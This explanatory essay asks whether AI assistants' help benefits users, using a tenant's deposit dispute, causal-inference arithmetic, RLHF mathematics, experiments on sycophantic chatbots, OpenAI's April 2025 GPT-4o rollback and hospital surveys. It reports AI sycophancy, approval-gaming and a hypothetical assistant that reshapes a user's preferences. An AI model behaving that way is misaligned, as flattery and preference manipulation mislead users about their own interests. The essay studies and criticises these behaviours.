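# Checking whether an AI's help actually served the person it was meant to help

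## What it means for an AI's help to serve someone

Evaluating an AI's help means finding out how a person fared because of it. People now ask AI assistants (programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that answer in ordinary language) about rent disputes, symptoms, essays and marriages, and the usual evidence that an answer was good is that somebody liked it. Assistants are also trained on this kind of evidence. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues describe a common method in *Position* (2026), in which people compare candidate answers and mark the one they prefer, and training then makes answers of that kind more likely. They think this works well where a person can judge success on the spot, for instance whether a piece of code runs, but badly where the answer someone wants to hear differs from the one that would serve them. Medicine has long had the same problem, since a patient can be delighted with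 their hospital care but no healthier because of it.

### A tenant and a deposit

Suppose a tenant moves out of a flat and her landlord keeps the deposit because of a stained carpet. She describes the dispute to an AI assistant and asks for help getting the money back. The assistant writes a firm letter that cites the rules on deposits and sets a date for repayment. She likes the letter, clicks the thumbs-up, and sends it the next morning. The money arrives three weeks later.

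In that story, the AI's answer leads to her approval, then to an action, an outcome and perhaps a benefit, and any of these steps could have gone wrong. The letter could have cited another country's law. She approved it before anything had happened, and because she isn't a lawyer, she was mostly judging whether it sounded right. She could then have left it in a drafts folder or cut the one paragraph that mattered. The landlord could have ignored even a faultless letter. Or he could have been about to pay anyway, in which case the AI made no difference to the good outcome.

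People may also disapprove of help that served them. Suppose the stain really was her fault, and the answer explained this and suggested offering to split the cost. She might well click the thumbs-down, even if the answer saved her the cost of a court case.

Suppose 100 tenants in her position use the same assistant (the numbers here are invented). Ninety are satisfied with the help, and 70 get their deposit back. Sixty would have got it back without any AI, because their landlords were just slow or because a plain text message would have been enough. The assistant's benefit is therefore 10 more deposits returned per 100 tenants. A company could truthfully advertise "90 per cent satisfied", but that figure doesn't measure the benefit. At least 20 of the satisfied tenants didn't get their deposit back, since 30 tenants went unpaid and only 10 were dissatisfied. If asked whether the AI helped,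 most of the 70 who were paid would sincerely say yes, because they followed the advice and then got the money, even though 60 of them would have got it anyway.

The terms for these different quantities are easy to run together.

| Term | What it records | In the tenant's case |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A favourable judgement of an answer or conversation, given at or near the time | She clicks the thumbs-up |
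| Satisfaction | How content the person says they are with the help, judged against what they expected | She later calls the help excellent |
| Experience | What happened during the help | The assistant asked which country she lived in |
| Outcome | The state of the person's life, health, knowledge or affairs afterwards | The deposit is in her account |
| Benefit | The outcome with the help minus the outcome without it | She has the deposit and otherwise would not |

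The distinction between satisfaction and experience comes from health care. *Measuring Patient Experience and Patient Satisfaction* (Friedel, Siegel and colleagues, 2023), a review of hospital surveys in Europe and the United States, defines experience as the patient's own account of the care they received and the way they received it. Satisfaction also includes the patient's expectations and opinions. Expectations vary, so if two tenants receive the same letter, the one who expected a page of search results will be happier than the one who expected a solicitor. Expectations have less effect on answers about experience, but those answers still don't cover what happened to the deposit. Hospitals therefore use separate questionnaires for experience and for outcomes such as health-related quality of life.

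The tenant typed the question, judged the answer and stood to gain from it. Often different people fill these roles. The user is whoever types to the AI and reads its answers. The recipient is the person the help is meant to benefit, who may be a patient whose doctor consults the AI and who never sees its answers. A rater is anyone who scores the answer, including a paid annotator who compares two draft letters and never learns whether the landlord paid.

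In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) show that one AI tool can affect several groups of people. They imagine a company deciding whether to give 5,000 engineers an AI coding assistant, based on a vendor's figures about "the developer". They identify five groups with something at stake: senior engineers, junior engineers, security engineers, managers, and the people who will use the finished software but not the assistant. They argue that evaluators should list such groups and their goals before choosing what to measure. The real failures they collect include a health-care system that optimised the insurer's costs when it should have put patients' needs first.

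Whether help served its recipient is a narrower question than whether it did good overall, which also depends on the landlord's interests. A letter that wins the tenant money she did not deserve has still served her.

### The outcome nobody observes

Write $Y_i(1)$ for how things turn out for person $i$ with the help, and $Y_i(0)$ for how they would turn out without it. The benefit to that person is

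$$\text{benefit}_i = Y_i(1) - Y_i(0).$$

For the tenants, let $Y$ be 1 if the deposit comes back and 0 if not. A tenant who gets her deposit back only because of the letter scores 1 − 0 = 1. One whose landlord would have paid anyway scores 1 − 1 = 0. One whose landlord was ready to pay, but took offence at the letter and refused, scores 0 − 1 = −1.

Statisticians call the two quantities potential outcomes. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) traces the idea to Jerzy Neyman's work on agricultural field trials in 1923 and credits Donald Rubin with making it popular in the 1970s. Each person either gets the help or goes without, so only one of the two outcomes can be observed. *Causal Inference* (2025) calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference, a name the statistician Paul Holland gave it in 1986. More data about the same tenant would not solve the problem because, as *An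 introduction to Causal Modelling* stresses, the limit is one of logic. Researchers can instead estimate an average effect by comparing people who got the help with a control group of similar people who did not. In the example, that average is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10.

An average effect of 0.10 is consistent with very different effects on individual tenants. The letter may have helped 10 of 100 tenants recover their deposits and changed nothing for the other 90. Or it may have helped 25 and cost 15 the deposits they would otherwise have recovered, while 45 would have recovered theirs either way and 15 never would have. In both cases, 70 tenants recover their deposits with the AI and 60 without it. A tenant deciding whether to use the assistant would like to know which case applies to her, but she can't learn that from the totals.

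We also need to specify what "without it" means. If the realistic alternative to the AI is a free advice line whose callers recover their deposits 68 times in 100, the benefit falls from 10 in 100 to 2. Mondal and Bhardwaj define the utility of an AI system as the change it makes in a person's ability to achieve a goal. They allow the baseline to be either what the person could do before using the system or what they could do unassisted at the same later date. The earlier baseline can work for lasting changes in skill, but it would be badly wrong for the deposit. None of the 100 tenants had their money before they asked for help, so a before-and-after comparison would credit the AI with all 70 recoveries.

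The notation assumes that one person's outcome does not depend on who else gets the help. That could fail here if landlords began to receive the same letter by the hundred and learnt to ignore it. Recovery of the deposit is also only one outcome. Some of the 60 tenants whose landlords would have paid anyway may have got their money a month sooner, or slept better while they waited. Mondal and Bhardwaj list such indicators separately and regard adding them up as a way of hiding things, though a decision may in the end need a single weighted score.

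### Four standards for a good outcome

Everyone agrees what success looks like in the deposit example. Success is harder to define for much of what people bring to an AI, such as whether to leave a job, how to live with a diagnosis, or what to say to a sister. An evaluator could use one of four main standards for a good outcome: the person met their stated goal, their well-being rose, they endorse the help in hindsight, or they can now do more unaided. Choosing among these resembles an old philosophical dispute about what is good for a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* article sorts theories on this question into those based on pleasure, those based on satisfied desires, and those that list goods such as knowledge or friendship, which may be good even for people who do not want them.

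The person's own stated goal is a useful standard for judging help, but it fails when achieving the goal would harm them. Its advantages are that the person chose the goal, it is on record before the help begins, and medicine has questionnaires built around each patient's own goals. Philosophers illustrate the problem with an angry adolescent, forbidden to go to a nightclub, who for a moment wants to kill himself to spite his mother. Nobody thinks he would be better off if he got what he wanted. A more ordinary example is a tenant who wants to beat her landlord in court over a deposit, whatever it costs, and wins after spending three times what the deposit was worth.

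Adding up satisfied desires over a whole life does not solve the problem. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving for itself each morning. An addict would satisfy a strong desire every day and gain nothing. An assistant that prompted small wants and then met them would also score well on this measure.

Goals can also be too modest. The encyclopedia describes an orphan raised in a monastery who turns down work as a cook or gardener outside it because he has no idea what that life would be like. A tenant who doesn't know that the law entitles her to compensation on top of her deposit will ask only for the deposit. An evaluator who asks what she would want if she knew the facts is replacing her stated goal with an estimate of a better-informed one. Even her actual wants may conflict. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal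 and Tran, 2026) draws on psychology and economics to describe preferences as layered, with passing urges, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and general values all present at once.

Well-being may avoid this problem because it concerns how a person is doing rather than what they want, but it is hard to measure. Anderson and colleagues use the word for a person's longer-term functioning and life outcomes, as distinct from mood. A smoker may enjoy every cigarette but despise the habit. In practice, evaluators mostly learn about well-being by asking people how they feel, and people can feel better because they believe something false. If the assistant wrongly tells the tenant that landlords in her city never have to return a deposit, she may stop worrying but lose her money.

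Robert Nozick's thought experiment, the experience machine, is an extreme case of this. The machine would give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel, while you floated in a tank and believed it was all real. Nozick thought plugging in would be a great mistake, because people want to do things, not merely feel as if they are doing them. The encyclopedia warns against treating this as a quick refutation of the view that pleasure is what counts. The warning is fair for practical evaluation, because many false comforts collapse within weeks and a later measurement catches them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) provides some evidence that what comforts people can have worse consequences for them. Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or useful.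 Participants felt better understood by a sycophantic AI than by a neutral one, yet over three weeks they reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions. A later mood survey will still miss a comforting error that the person never discovers.

A person seems better able to judge an AI's help later, when she knows how things went, but the AI may have changed her standards by then. With hindsight, she can say that the blunt advice stung and was right, or that she regrets having sent the letter. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where hindsight is less reliable. Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food. The developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health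 raises it more than nagging her about vegetables. She ends up eating badly, free of guilt and truly content. She now endorses the help, though it would have horrified her when she first asked for it.

The same paper gives a toy calculation. At each step, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob as he is now would score the first exposure at −100, but once converted, he would score each further exposure at +100. If his scores are simply added up, the best policy over any run of more than two steps is to convert him. The scores alone don't show whether that influence is legitimate. Even if the converted Bob's scores seem worthless here, the same scores could come from a patient teacher introducing him to poetry, which most people would applaud.

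Relying on what a person wanted at the outset is no safer. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a therapy chatbot trained on what its client endorses at the start. It would keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that the client might later have come to question. They compare eight ways of defining success when preferences change, and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the best action. They are somewhat reassured that people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

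A person's endorsement of a choice can change even when no AI is trying to change it. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people came to value the option they had chosen more and the one they had rejected less, mainly when their initial preferences were weak. A tenant who settled for half her deposit may later decide that half was fair. A lack of regret isn't much reassurance either. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found in *Who's in Charge?* that most Claude users who had adopted false beliefs validated by the AI continued to believe them.

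A test of what a person can do unaided is harder to distort with flattery. The test takes the AI away, sets a fresh problem, and checks whether the person manages it better than they would have without the AI's earlier help. This is clearly the right test for a pupil or a trainee surgeon, but it makes little sense for the tenant, who wanted her money. An assistant that withheld the letter and coached her through housing law would have used up an evening she needed to teach her a skill she never asked for. Philosophers call this complaint the charge of élitism against lists of what is good for people. One answer is a hybrid view, on which knowledge or skill benefits a person only if they also want it or enjoy it. Losing a skill doesn't always harm a person either. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. The loss would matter more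 to a sailor whose GPS might fail.

The standards can favor different kinds of help, even within a single experiment. In *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), people wrote gratitude letters or reflections, either with an AI that wrote alongside them or with one that prompted them to find their own words. Co-writing improved positive mood more and received higher ratings for user experience, while prompting did more to preserve people's feeling that the text was their own. Among the co-writers, those who accepted more of the AI's suggestions rated the experience more highly but felt less in control. A sense of ownership is weaker evidence than a test of unaided writing, but anyone choosing between these two designs would first have to decide what the help was for.

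It is best to choose the measure of success case by case, before the results come in. For help recovering a deposit, the person's stated goal is enough, along with a check that they did not lose more than they gained by pursuing it. For help with grief or loneliness, well-being over months is a better measure, along with some check on whether the comforting things the AI said were true. Where the AI may have changed what a person wants, their endorsement should count for less, and it helps to ask them beforehand what they would consider a bad result.

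### The charge of paternalism

One objection is that an evaluator has no standing to contradict an adult who says the AI's answer was good, because she knows her own life and will live with the consequences. *SIGMA* (2026), which includes a written specification of how an AI model should behave, calls for treating users as "intelligent adults capable of determining what is good for them" for the same reasons. This view belongs to a tradition that includes John Stuart Mill, who held that a person's way of arranging their life is best because it is their own, and followers of Kant, who hold that overruling an adult's decision, however mistaken it looks, fails to respect them as a rational agent.

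The objection applies less to measurement than to what developers do with the measurements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* article, someone acts paternalistically when they interfere with another person's liberty or autonomy, without consent, because they think it will do that person good. A researcher who asks whether the deposit arrived doesn't interfere with anyone, but a developer who uses the replies to train an assistant to withhold what people ask for may well be interfering in this way.

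The tenant is the authority on whether she wanted the money, whether it mattered to her and whether the quarrel was worth it. But she has no special knowledge of what her landlord would have done if she had never written, and correcting her on that doesn't override her values. The objection is therefore a good reason not to decide for her what counts as a good outcome, but it gives little reason not to compare the outcome with what would have happened anyway.

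The usual reply about the standard itself is that one can still defer to people by asking them later about their own goals. If the tenant gave a thumbs-up but says six weeks later that the letter got her nowhere, discounting the thumbs-up means preferring her informed judgement to her uninformed one. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* distinguishes correcting people by a standard within their own point of view from correcting them by one wholly outside it, and a follow-up question about her own goals is the first kind. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein gave the idea its best-known wording in *Nudge*, their book on steering people's choices without forbidding any, where the aim is to make people "better off, as judged by themselves". Even the specification in *SIGMA* ranks frank assessments above agreeable ones, so its respect for users does not mean seeking their approval.

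Anderson and colleagues build on this reply by proposing that AI companies offer an opt-in mode aimed at long-term well-being. In this mode, the assistant may push back with a brief reason tied to the user's own stated goals, and the user can overrule it or switch the mode off. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the law of fiduciaries, people such as trustees who must act in someone else's best interests. On this view, a fiduciary gives advice and leaves the decision to the person being advised.

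The reply doesn't settle every case. Thaler and Sunstein's phrase is less clear than it looks, and the economist Robert Sugden has accused them of switching between two meanings of it (Sugden (2017) defends the charge against Sunstein's answer). Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, describes where it works and where it fails. It works when people had clear preferences beforehand, and when they have trouble with self-control and welcome the help. It gives no single answer when people would be content with whichever result they were steered towards, or when the steering produced the preference. Suppose one assistant encourages tenants to fight and another encourages them to settle. Those who fight end up proud of having stood their ground, and those who settle are glad to have avoided a year of letters. If both groups later say the AI served them well, their answers cannot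 show which assistant was better for them.

Giving people better information does not always close the gap between what they want and what serves them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that one can aim at what a person would want if better informed and still not know how to help someone whose values themselves change. Someone also has to decide when and how to ask people what they prefer, and Kanwal and Tran observe that asking helps form the preference. Anderson and colleagues concede that their own proposal has a similar problem, since defaults and labels steer people even in a mode they chose. Some recipients, such as infants and people with advanced dementia, cannot be asked at all.

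In such cases, someone other than the recipient decides what counts as having been helped. *Positive Alignment* (2026) lists individuals, communities, AI companies and democratic institutions as those who might have the standing to decide this, but doesn't choose among them.

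## Why approval of an AI's help can differ from its benefit

Checking whether help met any of these standards takes days or months, while giving a thumbs-up takes a second. AI companies therefore rely on approval to compare versions of an assistant and to train the next one. This training makes an assistant better at winning approval, but it may not leave its users better off.

### How ratings enter training

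A language model first learns to predict text from a vast amount of writing. Developers then use ratings to help train it to behave as an assistant. Suppose the model drafts two letters to the tenant's landlord, one fierce and one conciliatory, and a rater marks the one they prefer. After raters have compared many pairs of answers this way, developers train a second model, the preference model, to predict their choices.

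Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the mathematics of this procedure. The preference model gives each answer $y$ a score $r(y)$. A widely used formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into the chance that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater will prefer either one is 50 per cent. If one answer scores a point higher, its chance rises to about 73 per cent. Developers adjust the model until these predictions fit the raters' actual choices as closely as possible.

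After that, nobody needs to read every answer, because the preference model scores what the assistant writes. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the RLHF in the paper's title. Developers can also use the scores without further training through best-of-N selection, in which the assistant writes N answers and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

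Companies seldom train AI assistants on approval alone. Sharma and colleagues note that companies now also use examples generated from written principles, though human feedback is still central. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company behind ChatGPT combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The balance between these signals shapes how the assistant behaves.

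### Timing, checking and agreement

The most obvious reason approval can differ from benefit is that people rate an AI's help before they see its consequences. If a tenant gets help writing a letter, her thumbs-up may already be in the training data by the time she finds out whether the letter worked.

Raters also often can't check the answer. A tenant who knew the law on deposits probably wouldn't have needed the assistant, so the people who most need help tend to be the least able to judge it. A paid annotator who compares two letters about a stranger's carpet has a similar problem. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) studied novices who used an AI to find faults in machine-learning programs. Those who worked with a highly sycophantic version performed poorly, because it reinforced their misconceptions and they relied on it too much. Most users didn't notice the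 sycophancy.

Finally, people enjoy agreement and reward it, much as patients with colds give higher ratings to doctors who prescribe antibiotics. Shapira and colleagues suggest two ways this could happen among raters. A rater may prefer the more supportive answer without believing it, or may share the user's mistake and reward an answer they think is true. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, if shared mistakes matter much, the bias should be worst when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as with a thumbs-up button. They did not test this.

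Agreeing with a user conflicts with benefiting them only when the user is wrong. If a tenant is right about the law, an answer that agrees with her is both pleasant and correct, and it deserves her thumbs-up. Approval can therefore be a decent guide to benefit in most of an assistant's conversations but a bad one in the minority where the user needed correcting.

### What selecting on approval does to benefit

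A little arithmetic shows how much these causes matter. Let an answer's approval be

$$A = B + S,$$

where $B$ is its benefit and $S$ is its appeal, meaning everything that raises a rating without helping, such as flattery or a confident tone. Measure each as a distance from the average answer, and suppose that they follow bell curves. Let benefit have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1 and appeal a standard deviation of 2. Answers then differ twice as much in how appealing they are as in how much good they do. These numbers are invented.

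If benefit and appeal are independent, their variances add, so approval has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.24. Benefit accounts for one fifth of that variance and, on average, one fifth of any answer's extra approval. Picking the best-rated of thirty answers yields one roughly 2 standard deviations above average on approval. That is 4.47 points of extra approval, of which 0.89 is expected benefit and 3.58 is appeal. Someone who could see benefit directly and picked an answer 2 standard deviations above average on it would gain 2 points of benefit. Selecting on approval therefore captures only a little under half of the possible gain, though this is still much better than picking at random.

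The result changes if the more appealing answers tend to be the less beneficial ones, as they will among answers to a user who is mistaken. The covariance of two quantities measures how far they rise and fall together, and it is negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. In general, the expected benefit of an answer with approval $A$ is

$$E[B \mid A] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(B) + \mathrm{Cov}(B,S)}{\mathrm{Var}(A)} \, A.$$

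With a covariance of −1.5, the top of the fraction is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The variance of approval is 1 + 4 − 3 = 2, so its standard deviation is 1.41. An answer 2 standard deviations above average on approval now has an expected benefit of −0.71, which is worse than that of an answer picked at random. Picking answers with even higher approval would lower the expected benefit further.

| Covariance of benefit and appeal | Standard deviation of approval | Expected benefit of an answer 2 standard deviations above average on approval |
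|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.24 | 0.89 |
| −0.5 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 1.73 | 0 |
| −1.5 | 1.41 | −0.71 |

Selecting on approval does harm when the covariance between appeal and benefit falls below minus the variance of benefit, here −1. That can happen only if answers vary more in appeal than in benefit. Selecting on approval is fairly safe when answers differ enormously in benefit and hardly at all in appeal, as with code that either runs or crashes. It is riskier for advice about a marriage, which tends to vary much more in appeal than in benefit.

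Shapira and colleagues prove a matching result for training. When training pressure is light, the average of any feature of the assistant's answers changes by about

$$\beta \, \mathrm{Cov}(\text{feature}, \text{score}),$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the pressure and the covariance is taken over the answers the model gave beforehand. If the feature is benefit and the score is approval, that covariance is $\mathrm{Var}(B) + \mathrm{Cov}(B,S)$, the top of the fraction above. It equals 1 in the independent case and −0.5 in the last row of the table. Under heavy pressure the direction can flip, because a few answers with freakishly high scores come to dominate. The starting model matters too. If it already corrects a particular mistake almost every time, training has few agreeable answers to amplify.

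They also measured how often agreeing with a user's mistake scores higher than correcting it. They took factual questions to which a user had attached a wrong belief and generated 128 answers to each, telling the model to endorse the mistake in half and correct it in the other half. Publicly available preference models then scored the answers. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. As the theory predicts, when N grew in best-of-N selection, the assistant endorsed the user's mistake more often on those questions and less often on the rest.

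On most of these questions, the preference models scored the truthful answer above the agreeable one. But every question had a known right answer, which a rater could in principle look up. Nobody can look up whether the tenant's landlord is reasonable, and on questions like that the models could well score agreement higher more often.

### Experiments with agreeable assistants

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often assistants take the user's side. They gave 11 models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, 11,587 queries about things people had done or were considering. The models affirmed the user's action 49 per cent more often than humans did. Two thousand of the queries came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, and the forum had ruled against the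 person asking in all of them. The models sided with that person in 51 per cent of these cases.

Three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States then tested how such answers affect people. In two, participants imagined themselves as the person at fault in a dispute taken from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 25 per cent more "in the right" than those who talked to the critical one, and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. The effects were larger in the two experiments with imagined disputes, where ratings of being in the right were 43 and 62 per cent higher and willingness to make amends was 21 and 28 per cent lower.

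Participants also rated the sycophantic answers 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality, trusted the AI that gave them more and were more inclined to use it again. They often described it as objective, fair or honest, which fits the idea that raters have trouble telling agreement from good judgement. In one of the experiments, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those who were told it was an AI trusted the writer less, but the reply swayed them just as much.

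These experiments provide stronger evidence about what people approved of than about what benefited them. They measured people's intentions just after reading or chatting, with no follow-up to see who apologised or whether friendships recovered. The closest measure of behaviour was a letter to the other person, in which 75 per cent of people in the critical condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent in the sycophantic condition. The real conflicts also had no outside verdict on who was at fault, so some people who felt vindicated may have been right. Because the comparison AI disapproved of what people had done, part of the difference may come from criticism making people contrite rather than flattery making them stubborn.

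A neutral comparison helps to separate those two effects. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) created a neutral AI by removing validating language from an assistant's replies. In an experiment with 1,099 people, each participant had a single conversation with an AI about a conflict. Those who talked to the sycophantic version did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral one. The two teams studied different questions, so this doesn't overturn the earlier result, but it suggests that criticism caused part of it.

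Their main trial followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those assigned to an AI had 12 conversations with it on topics such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, which the researchers chose because uncritical support might harm the user. People with the sycophantic AI found the conversations more helpful than people with the neutral one did, felt better after them and were more determined to follow the advice. Yet after three weeks their emotional well-being was no different. They did worse on one measure, satisfaction with real-world social interactions, averaging 5.51 on a 7-point scale against 5.70, though the difference was small and the researchers had labelled the measure exploratory in advance. In terms of the arithmetic, the sycophantic AI had much more appeal and about the same benefit, or slightly less.

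The problem remained when people could choose between AIs. Another 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, all unlabelled, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. In a separate experiment, 391 people rated particular kinds of support, and the sycophantic AI scored higher than the neutral one for emotional support and making people feel valued, but not detectably higher for practical advice and new perspectives. A rating of the advice alone may therefore depend less on an answer's appeal than an overall rating does.

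Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one was told to be mildly sycophantic, one was told to be strongly sycophantic, and one had no special instructions. All four did about equally well on a test of general knowledge, but their accuracy differed widely when a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer. The version told to prioritise accuracy still had the right answer 82 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the version without special instructions and 9 per cent for the strongly sycophantic one.

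Two hundred people then discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the four versions. They gave the accurate version an average of 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, against 4.41 for the version without instructions. The accurate version also scored lowest for respect. The two sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the version without instructions, perhaps because that version was already so agreeable. On one set of test questions, the version without instructions matched the user's stated view 72 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would be neutral.

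A different group of 198 people used the same four versions of the AI to get feedback on two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. The AI could comment on the drafts but not rewrite them. Another AI model then graded the first and final drafts from 0 to 5 without knowing which version had given the feedback. Drafts improved by 0.30 points on average, and their final quality did not differ detectably between versions of the AI.

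The people who rated their satisfaction were not the people in the writing study, so these results don't quite show that people disliked a version that helped them just as much. Nobody measured accuracy in the conversations people rated, and the policy questions had no right answers. The accurate version was also instructed to skip unnecessary praise and be brief, so people may have objected to its manner rather than its disagreement. In the writing study, the estimated difference in final score between the accurate and ordinary versions was 0.03 points, with a margin of error of about 0.15 either way. That margin is half the average improvement, so the study could have missed a worthwhile difference. Nearly two thirds of the writers also called their English advanced, which may have left little for any feedback to improve.

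### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down in real use

Experiments of this kind pay people to have conversations they might not otherwise have had. Sharma and colleagues looked instead at real conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work. They call a conversation disempowering if it leaves someone with less accurate beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their values. These effects are seldom directly visible in a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for them. For example, an assistant that confirms a user's theory that they are being followed has the potential to distort the user's beliefs, whether or not the user is persuaded.

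Claude itself classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, occurred in only about 1 conversation in 1,300, usually because the assistant had validated what the user already thought. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at around 8 per cent.

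The evidence on approval comes from another sample, of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowering potential received a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. This held for beliefs, values and actions. The pattern partly reversed when users seemed to have acted on what the assistant told them. For example, some sent a partner or relative a message it had drafted, then came back to say that it hadn't sounded like them. Ratings were below average where the transcript showed that a user's actions or value judgements had actually gone wrong, but users who had taken on false beliefs still gave above-average ratings.

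This pattern seems to reflect both when people rated the help and whether they could check it. People rated the help lower once they had seen it go wrong, unless it had also left them unable to tell that it had. But the lower ratings are weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers often identified a bad outcome by the user's expressions of regret, and people who write that they regret following the advice will tend to click the thumbs-down. The count also misses anyone who acted on the advice, regretted it and never returned to the conversation.

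The sample has other limits. People choose whether to leave feedback, and Anthropic says in its summary of the research that those who do may not be typical and that the ratings probably over-represent very good and very bad conversations. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so it can't show which answer the user liked. The ratings also can't show how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. People who ask an AI whether their partner is a narcissist may simply give a thumbs-up more readily than people whose code won't run, although Sharma and colleagues found a consistent pattern within subject areas.

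A bias in raw ratings may not carry over into training. To test whether this one did, Sharma and colleagues made up 360 conversations likely to draw disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each, and used best-of-N selection with a preference model trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting more strongly on the preference model's scores barely changed the share of disempowering answers. It did not favor such answers as strongly as the thumbs-up data might lead one to expect, but it did not do much to screen them out either. The model that judged which answers were disempowering was inconsistent, which would tend to hide a modest effect in either direction.

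### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described how user approval helped a worse model get through both training and testing. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The company said at the time that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. It began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

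According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement. One was a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. OpenAI still considers these clicks useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separates the effects.

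Approval also misled OpenAI in its decision to release the update. The company had run an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and their ratings and usage are compared with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the formal tests before release measured sycophancy, so the testers had no figures to support their concern. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response and later called this "the wrong call". It said it would add tests for sycophancy and be willing to block future releases based on testers' judgement, even when A/B results looked good.

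The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

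## What medicine found when it compared satisfaction with health

OpenAI's promise to give weight to long-term satisfaction assumes that satisfied people tend to be better off. Medical research offers a test of that assumption, because health systems have surveyed millions of patients and researchers have checked some of the answers against medical bills and death records. The results depend largely on whether the researchers compared patients with each other or hospitals with each other.

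### How a patient survey came to affect hospital pay

Patients know things about their care that medical records seldom show, such as whether the nurses listened or whether anyone explained the new pills. Hays (2015), in *Can patients be satisfied to death?*, calls patients the best source of information on communication, courtesy and access to care. Hospitals also have practical reasons to ask them. Trinh, Fortier and Kain (2019), in *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings*, note that satisfied patients are more likely to keep to their treatment and to recommend the hospital to family and friends.

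The main survey of hospital patients in the United States is HCAHPS (Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems). It belongs to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. According to CMS's *HCAHPS Fact Sheet* (2022), the agency wanted the survey to let patients compare hospitals, give hospitals a reason to improve, and make them answerable for the public money they receive. Hospitals began using it in October 2006, and CMS first published scores in March 2008.

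Hospitals send the survey to a random sample of adult patients between two days and six weeks after they go home. A typical question, from CMS's *Crosswalk of Updated HCAHPS Survey Questions*, is "During this hospital stay, how often did nurses listen carefully to you?" Most of the survey measures patients' experience, but they also give the hospital an overall rating and say whether they would recommend it.

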